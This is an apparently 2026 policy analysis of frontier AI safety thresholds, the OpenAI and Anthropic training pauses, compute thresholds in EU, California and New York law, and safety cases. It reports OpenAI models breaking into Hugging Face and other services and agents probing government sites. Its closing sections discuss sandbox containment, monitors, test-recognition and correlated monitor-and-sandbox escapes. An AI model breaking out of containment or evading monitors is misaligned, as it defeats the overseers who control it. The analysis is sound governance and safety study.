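OpenAI's first pauses followed the July test in which its models broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. Immediately afterward, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any job in which they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

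OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. During the pause, OpenAI tried to break into its own research systems, strengthened them, and extended its monitoring. Before the incident, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it had not monitored some training runs in which models used tools.

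OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of why it paused. When it announced the two-week pause on 18 August, it cited both the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattack. On 1 September, it described the same pause as a response to the break-in, meant to harden its training systems. The second account fits better, because the break-in had shown that OpenAI needed better isolation and monitoring.

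The threshold had a clearer effect on Astra. On 7 August, the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI paused any Astra activity that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. Axios reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI gradually moved the paused work into better-protected systems, starting with safety and alignment research. It never stopped all work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI intended to release Astra eventually, and it did so 27 days after the warning.

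This is the best example so far of a written threshold making a company stop work. OpenAI had defined its Critical level more than a year earlier, and it halted work the same week it judged that a model might have reached that level. But the break-in had just shown how much damage a model could do in a poorly isolated system. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have read its definition of Critical less strictly.

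OpenAI treated its largest planned reinforcement learning run differently from the rest, keeping it on hold while it trained and tested smaller versions to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Before restarting the run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment as well as better isolation. It didn't announce how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met its own standard when it went ahead.

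### The second OpenAI pause

Another accident stopped OpenAI's training in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Agents had probed government sites, according to the headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. KQED reports that this was the company's second pause in three months.

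This pause was shorter than the first but broader. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had also stopped using its most advanced models internally. On 23 October, the company announced that this work had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training.

Astra had already reached the top of OpenAI's scale, so no cyber threshold could have triggered this pause. The incident also suggests that OpenAI's August changes were incomplete, although they included stronger controls on internet access.

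Eight days into the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general rule that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Work would stop by default until the developer had evidence to support continuing, whereas under a capability threshold it continues until someone shows that a model may have crossed the line. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put the rule into practice.

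### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had already held back a model before its November announcement. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said the company held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could have required the delay.

The announcement of 30 November covered two separate measures. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The delay slows down a model that doesn't exist yet, while the release pause keeps finished models from the public but doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from using them in its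 own research.

Amodei said Anthropic delayed training because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He wanted to improve the new model's alignment and better protect its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, according to Amodei, the delay was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one. He also did not attribute it to the research threshold, which Anthropic had declared met 20 days earlier. The same worry about rapid progress may well have led to both the declaration and the delay, but the measures the policy required after the declaration did not include a pause.

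Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. She also reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Those transfers are the best available answer to the suspicion that the delay is for show. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a batch of models and would now spend its time and computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. That is possible, and delaying one stage sets a company back much less if the others continue. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the company used its public statement as cover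 for racing ahead. A better way to settle the question is through the outside evaluators to whom Anthropic has begun giving access like that of employees. They could report what the company's computers were doing in December. Amodei said in September that such access is the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

Anthropic will also try out a rule that pauses some work without testing for dangerous capabilities. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. If METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of task that models can handle grows by about 9 percent in 14 days, and by 46 to 77 percent in 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait is therefore more useful as practice than for slowing development. But the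 rule is simple to apply, because Anthropic only has to decide whether a model is its best so far.

### Did pausing alone hand the lead to others?

The companies that paused in 2026 remained leading developers, so events that year didn't support the most pessimistic version of the collective action argument. Anthropic's shares also rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. One morning's share price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the announcement, especially since unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption.

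These pauses were short, however. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. He said the lead over Chinese models is usually no more than 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that. A company could accept one such delay, perhaps two, but not the year or more that the highest safeguards might take to build.

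OpenAI's August pause also gives some idea of whether rivals follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. So Anthropic did not join in when a rival stopped some of its work, much as one would expect from its own argument.

By mid-September, Amodei had changed his tone. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. Around the same time, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting Sam Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Two and a half months later, Anthropic announced its own delay. OpenAI's example may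 have made that easier, but Amodei also cited AI's accelerating progress as a reason to slow down, and Anthropic might have acted on that concern anyway.

### When does a written threshold bind?

A threshold works best when the safeguards are ready in time and nothing has to stop, as with Anthropic's ASL-3 protections in 2025. A pause means the preparation was late, so it would be unfair to judge thresholds only by the pauses they cause.

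Incidents still stopped more work than thresholds did in 2026. Nobody at OpenAI could dispute that the break-in had happened, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a model meets a definition. The company also knew roughly what it had to fix, so it could expect to restart soon. It couldn't use a rival's conduct as an excuse, because its own systems had failed. But an incident stops work only after a model has done something dangerous, and capability thresholds were supposed to stop work before that happened.

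The year also provides a rough test of the argument that burdensome consequences discourage developers from honestly declaring that they have crossed a threshold. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical even though this delayed the model, which counts against the argument. Anthropic's behaviour fits it better. The company never declared that it had crossed either of its old research thresholds, which carried heavier duties, but it declared that it had met the new one once the implied consequences no longer included a pause. This comparison doesn't prove much, because Anthropic's progress had also sped up by then and its duties to investors gave it another reason to disclose that it had met the threshold.

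No company has yet faced the hardest case, in which a model crosses a threshold, its safeguards will take a year or more to build, and rivals keep developing their own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* called commercial pressure the real test of OpenAI's rules. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before facing that test. OpenAI has kept its promise to halt, but it specified Astra's safeguards within weeks.

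## Have thresholds written into law lasted longer?

The thresholds in AI law have lasted longer than most company thresholds. The EU set its threshold in 2024 and California set one in 2025, and neither has changed. But these thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), rather than on dangerous abilities. A threshold can therefore stay the same while the abilities of the models above and below it change greatly.

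Computation has clear advantages for a lawmaker. A developer can estimate it before training begins, usually by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, then multiplying by six. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Computation has no top score, so it can't saturate as a test does. The total also can't be lowered by a model failing on purpose or a developer testing carelessly.

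However, computation is only a rough guide to danger. Lawmakers have mostly used it to decide which developers must give them information and a safety plan, so if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some extra work but doesn't have to stop.

### The main lines

| Law | Line | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers report their training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
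| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk, so developers must test the model, reduce the risk and report serious incidents | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers publish a report with each new model; those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports and registration with the state | In force from 1 January 2027 |

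The US order lasted the shortest time. President Biden signed it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. The threshold therefore ended for political reasons, before technical progress had made it obsolete.

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The developer can argue at the same time that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size. A much lower threshold carries lighter duties. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language.

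New York rewrote its law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the final version in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million to train, while the final version uses California's definition.

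The original had also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such ban. New York kept the numerical threshold but removed its strictest consequence, much as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

### How a computation line ages

Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^25 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^23, in three years. In a little over four years it would take less than 10^23, so a model with that ability could fall below even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

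Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a factor of 2.8 a year, so three is a reasonable round number. At the rates in Epoch's range, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, so small models may gain less than average.

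The threshold may now be losing meaning much faster. In the example from Anthropic's policy, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year for overall progress to double. METR's central estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress has doubled. If that estimate and the figures in the example are about right, the threshold loses as much meaning in one year as it used to lose in three.

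Meanwhile, developers keep using more computation. If the largest training runs also triple each year, a developer that starts at 10^25 FLOP will be using 2.7 × 10^26 three years later, and many less advanced developers will have passed 10^25 too. By June 2025, just over two years after GPT-4 became the first model above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. That spring, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published a forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

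The EU's threshold is therefore becoming too low to single out the leading models, and also too high to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. Raising it would fix the first problem but exclude more models that have that ability.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen thresholds that track the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says its threshold is meant to capture these models, and mentions updating it so that it continues to do so. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) likewise aims to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that less advanced models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this might require more legislation.

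Following the frontier makes sense for early warning. If new dangers appear first in the largest models, a government that watches those models will learn of them before smaller developers can reproduce them. Following the frontier works badly for a danger that everyone already knows about. A model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon will be just as dangerous when a small company can build it cheaply. By then, more developers will be able to build such a model, and a law that follows the frontier will cover fewer of them.

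This had started to happen by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The further training that produced R1 probably added far too little to reach the threshold.

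### What the total leaves out

When lawmakers chose these thresholds, nearly all training computation went into pretraining, which a developer plans in advance. Reinforcement learning can now take a large share, and a developer can keep adding more of it. California and New York count it, along with fine-tuning and other material changes, and the EU counts cumulative training computation, so a model can cross a threshold after pretraining ends. For example, a model pretrained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold, but another 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would put it above.

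Computation also isn't equally useful at every stage of training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, an older and generally less capable model. Ranking the two by FLOP would therefore have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

None of these totals includes the computation used to run a model after training. A model can do better if it has more time to reason or if several copies attempt the same problem. Suppose that using 100 times as much computation for each answer makes up for training with a tenth as much. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 2 × 10^25, but only the second would be above the EU's threshold. The developer might not know that the smaller model was performing this well, because customers decide how much computation to use on each task.

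Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, creates a similar gap because a small model can inherit much of a large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The European Commission tried to close this gap in its guidelines. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer has to count the computation that went into the original model as well as the distillation. That works when a company distils its own model, but a company that distils a rival's model through the rival's public service may not know how much computation the rival used.

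New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The final definition, like California's, doesn't mention distillation. Both definitions count changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but it is unclear whether training a new, smaller model on an old one's answers is such a change.

### Has anyone used the means of revision?

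The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission can also add benchmarks. It had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the current consolidated text, although EU lawmakers had just amended other parts of the Act.

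The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider the model's size, data, test results, autonomy and number of users. This is the EU's best remedy for an outdated computation threshold, because it could cover a small, dangerous model without also covering many harmless ones. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any such designation. It would need evidence of what a model can do to designate it, so it would face the problem of saturated tests that the threshold was supposed to avoid.

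California made its definition of a frontier model harder to revise. An analysis from the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition and replaced it with yearly recommendations. The Department of Technology must now review the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. An August copy of the state's register of such reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed.

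The California Department of Technology said on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page that it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026. The Hugging Face break-in, Astra's Critical rating and Anthropic's declaration about automated research all came after that deadline. The department can still consider them, since the law requires it to assess recent developments, but outsiders can't use this year's form to explain what these events mean for the definition.

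The law also directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before training starts. Those criteria favour definitions based on computation over ones based on measured ability. They don't cover what the department should do if the simplest definition stops matching the danger. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. Starting in 2028, a new office in New York will be able to use yearly reports to recommend changes.

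A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would need less revision than a fixed one. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's computation. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, instead of a number that keeps rising. But a developer would have to know how much computation its rivals had used, and the law would stop covering old models as training runs grew, even if those models were still dangerous.

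### When a company's threshold becomes a legal duty

Computation decides which developers the law covers. To decide what counts as a dangerous ability, lawmakers have mostly relied on the developers' own thresholds.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and how they apply safeguards based on the results. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. New York copied these duties, but requires developers to describe their approach "in detail". New York's law also lets the state write more rules.

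These laws do fix two things that companies used to decide for themselves. One is the definition of catastrophe. In both states, it means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves weapons, a cyberattack or other crime committed by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. Anthropic raised the bar for a catastrophe in its own policy, but it can't raise the one that applies to its legal duties.

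The other is part of the baseline for marginal risk. A developer can disregard dangerous information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". So the developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

The EU goes further on the thresholds themselves. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable. Signatories must also assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and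 nuclear weapons.

The Code addresses several gaps in the company policies. Astra has reached Critical, the highest level on OpenAI's cyber scale, so OpenAI would need to add a higher one to keep using tiers under the Code. OpenAI also has to assess manipulation, which it dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, describe this in their frameworks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power. A company that disbanded its risk team would have to explain who had taken over the work.

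### Do these duties slow loosening or reward vagueness?

The duty to justify changes probably has a modest effect. It gives journalists and researchers a written justification to criticise, and a developer that plans to weaken a threshold has to consider how it would defend the change in public. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report violations.

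But the justification doesn't have to be good, and no official has to approve it. The deadline is also long enough that a company could withdraw a version before having to explain it. Anthropic replaced two of its 2026 policies after only 27 days. Anthropic already publishes its reasons with each revision, so the rule matters more for developers that have been less open.

The duty to follow the framework creates a worse incentive, because it gives companies a reason to promise less. The law penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, provided the framework covers the required topics. A company that promises a particular test by a particular date therefore risks a penalty that it would be unlikely to face if it promised only "appropriate" measures.

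Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the company's framework required for models with a High cyber rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Whoever was right, OpenAI could not have used this defence if the wording had been clearer.

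To comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 that covers cyberattack, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Its RSP remains a separate, voluntary policy. This lets Anthropic set goals in the RSP that it isn't sure of meeting, but it also means that changes to the RSP may not need a legal justification. California could dispute that, since SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and much of the RSP fits that description.

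Anthropic's compliance framework partly makes up for the missing cyber threshold in the RSP. If the company lifted its restrictions on a model capable of dangerous cyberattacks, critics could at least check whether it had followed the framework.

There is only weak evidence that SB 53 caused the loosening of early 2026, even though Anthropic removed the language implying a pause less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic had already put its legal commitments elsewhere, and it gave competition as its reason for the change. California's penalty is also small. A court can impose at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and much less for the leading developers. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version lawmakers first passed would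 have allowed ten times as much.

The Code's requirement that tiers be measurable guards better against vagueness, but someone has to check the measurements. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has to work partly with definitions that developers wrote. Developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the law doesn't require them to disclose that these were choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders compare companies, though a company could still disclose a bad choice without changing it.

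The computation threshold also relies on what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about computation. An outsider can't determine the total FLOP by using the finished model, even though the developer may be able to count it easily.

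### What governments have enforced

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers therefore risk much more by ignoring the EU's thresholds than by ignoring California's. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

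So far, the Commission has asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission also has few staff for the amount of work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

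The first big case may depend on when the law starts to apply. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. Stanciuc's account gives the argument that it does, which is that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, a model trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP could do real damage while the Commission had little power to respond.

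California's law has a different gap. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. So OpenAI probably didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in, unless the model had deceived the company to escape its controls.

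The US now has even less of a written threshold at the federal level. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

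The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials can change secret criteria quickly, without waiting for a delegated act or a yearly review, and developers can't design a model to fall just below a threshold they don't know. But they also can't prepare safeguards for that threshold in advance, and outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to every company or when that standard changes.

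## How can an if-then commitment stay meaningful as models and tests change?

Every test eventually becomes easy, but a developer can decide in advance what it will do when a test stops working. Most proposals for repairing if-then commitments either require the developer to make that decision early or give someone else a role in making it.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Under a reversed burden of proof, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that its model is below the threshold. This addresses saturation because when a rule-out test becomes too easy, the developer loses its evidence that the model is safe and must apply the safeguards.

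The earlier invented example shows how much the standard of proof matters. The chance that a model was over the threshold was 0.3 percent after a fail on a good test, 4 percent after a fail with poor elicitation, 10.3 percent after a pass on a saturated test and 35 percent after a pass on a good one. If a policy requires safeguards only when a model is more likely than not to be over the threshold, none of these results triggers them. If the developer must instead show that the chance is below 1 percent to avoid safeguards, every result except the fail on a good test triggers them.

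This proposal has the best record so far. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without waiting for proof that the model had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI did much the same when it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High threshold or that Astra had reached its Critical one.

A rule that presumes a model is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise fails if the developer also decides how much proof is enough. Anthropic concluded that its 2026 models were below the novel-weapons threshold while reporting substantial uncertainty about them, and its policy doesn't specify how much uncertainty would have been too much. The rule also becomes more burdensome as tests saturate, because eventually every leading model counts as dangerous. Companies can accept that when the required safeguard is a classifier. But if the safeguard is a halt to development, the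 rule would stop all work on new models, which no company is likely to accept voluntarily.

### How early does an alert have to come?

An alert threshold deals with safeguards that arrive late. If safeguards take *t* months to build and ability doubles every *d* months, then

alert level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(*t*/*d*)

If safeguards take nine months to prepare and ability doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 2.5 times, growing by a factor of 5.7, before the safeguards are ready. The alert therefore has to trigger at about one sixth of the dangerous level.

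Suppose the dangerous level is the ability to do tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. To give nine months of warning, the alert should be set at about 30 hours, just above the 27 hours that METR measured for public models in November 2026. But a developer that tests every three months might find its model just below the alert and not test again for three months. To allow for that gap, it needs to set the alert twelve months ahead, at about 17 hours, which public models have already passed.

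| Warning needed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1/2.4 of the dangerous level | 1/5.7 | 1/32 |
| 12 months | 1/3.3 | 1/10 | 1/102 |
| 3 years | 1/35 | 1/1,024 | About one millionth |

The last column shows what happens if progress speeds up. A developer that set its alert at one sixth, expecting a doubling time of 3.6 months, would have only four and a half months to do nine months of work. Anthropic's original buffer, a factor of six in effective compute, had the same weakness. It would last almost ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the policy's example, but less than five if effective compute doubled twice as often.

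The larger problem is that many dangerous capabilities can't be measured on a scale. Nobody can say what one sixth of the ability to coach a novice through making a weapon would look like. Developers can instead set alerts on precursory capabilities, the skills a model would need before it had the dangerous one, such as working out from a photograph why a cell culture died. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, takes a similar approach, starting with inexpensive tests of general capability and setting "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and Tracked Capability Levels serve the same purpose. The risk is that a model learns skills in an unexpected order and gains the dangerous one while still failing tests for a supposed precursor.

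False alarms are tolerable if the alert only requires the developer to prepare. A developer that starts building safeguards a year too early wastes some money but will probably need them anyway.

### Why extreme security is hard to attach to a threshold

Security against states doesn't fit this scheme well. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, explained several of the difficulties in a February 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. He says the main reason for wanting such security is that once AI can automate AI research, a developer can no longer confidently put an upper limit on what its systems can do in any field. It therefore has to prepare for every threat at once, including theft by a government.

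That level of security might not be technically possible yet, and experts disagree about how long a company could hold out against a determined state. It is also expensive. Painter notes that some frontier startups have fewer than 30 employees, and says someone told him that meeting the requirements might mean stopping all other work and moving the whole team to security. As companies got closer to needing such measures, they asked him more often whether the measures were commercially viable.

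The table shows that if security of this kind takes three years to build, the alert has to sit at about a thousandth of the dangerous level, or ten minutes for the one-month tasks in the example. The developer would have had to start when its models could do ten-minute tasks, long before anyone could have pointed to a dangerous model. The "if" in the commitment then serves no purpose, and the developer might as well promise to start now. Anthropic's "moonshot" security projects are closer to such a promise, since it launched them months before it declared its research threshold met.

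Painter suggested that developers might have to base some thresholds on how people use a model, or on reports of incidents, because tests were getting too hard to make. A company could tie its security measures to the share of its research that is led by AI. Usage is easier to observe than ability, although a company can define "research" and "led by AI" in ways that suit it. Incident reports are harder to dispute, but they come only after the damage has happened.

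He also wanted companies to settle the terms for leaving a commitment in an emergency, when a developer thinks the world is already in danger and that stopping would make matters worse. METR's escape clause told such a developer to warn the authorities and press for state intervention. Painter asked what would count as pressing for intervention, and whether the company would have to explain publicly why the risk had become so high. If nobody answers these questions beforehand, the company will answer them itself when it most wants to continue.

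### Safety cases instead of fixed tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it from causing one.
- It could do so but can be trusted not to.
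- For much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge it safe.

A rule-out test supports only the argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In his 2025 talk, Painter said that developers were relying on this argument and that it was getting harder to make for almost every threat. With a safety case, a developer can respond honestly by admitting that the model has the ability and basing the argument for safety on controls instead.

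The "strong argument" standard in Anthropic's policy allows for this shift. At the sabotage threshold, the argument may at first be simple and rely heavily on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether the model could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. For weapons, the argument has to show that jailbreaks are hard to find and sustain, and that thieves can't get the weights.

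OpenAI applied the idea to training in September 2026, after its own models had broken out of their test environments. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes AI systems behave in ways that are harder to predict than an aircraft or a reactor. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in detail. Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, the training team has to cover three subjects:

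- **Alignment training.** People and AI agents look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and the team tracks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** OpenAI secures both the sandbox and the systems around it, attacks them to find weaknesses, and keeps records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

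Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk independently, presenting both in a dissent report that the team has to respond to. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, review the result. Any one of them can stop the run.

The individual veto is a good feature. Suppose three reviewers each have a 40 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If one objection is enough, they stop the run 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³). If two have to agree, they stop it only 35 percent of the time. This assumes they judge independently, which is optimistic for executives of the same company working toward the same launch date. The guidelines try to counter the pressure to launch on time by making safety part of the performance reviews of leaders responsible for training, and by giving auditors enough access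 to check the argument.

The guidelines also cover evidence that goes out of date. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start carrying out a plan to pause every affected run. A fixed test has no such provision, so a model that has passed keeps its pass regardless of what people learn later.

A safety case, however, can be wrong in ways that a test score can't. Suppose that a model tries to break out of its sandbox 1,000 times during training, the monitor misses 5 percent of attempts, and the sandbox fails against 2 percent. If the two failures are unrelated, about one attempt succeeds unnoticed. But an attempt clever enough to beat the sandbox may also be clever enough to fool the monitor. If every attempt that beats the sandbox also fools the monitor, 20 succeed unnoticed. The measured failure rates are the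 same in both cases, so a developer that assumes independence without checking can underestimate the number of unnoticed escapes by a factor of 20.

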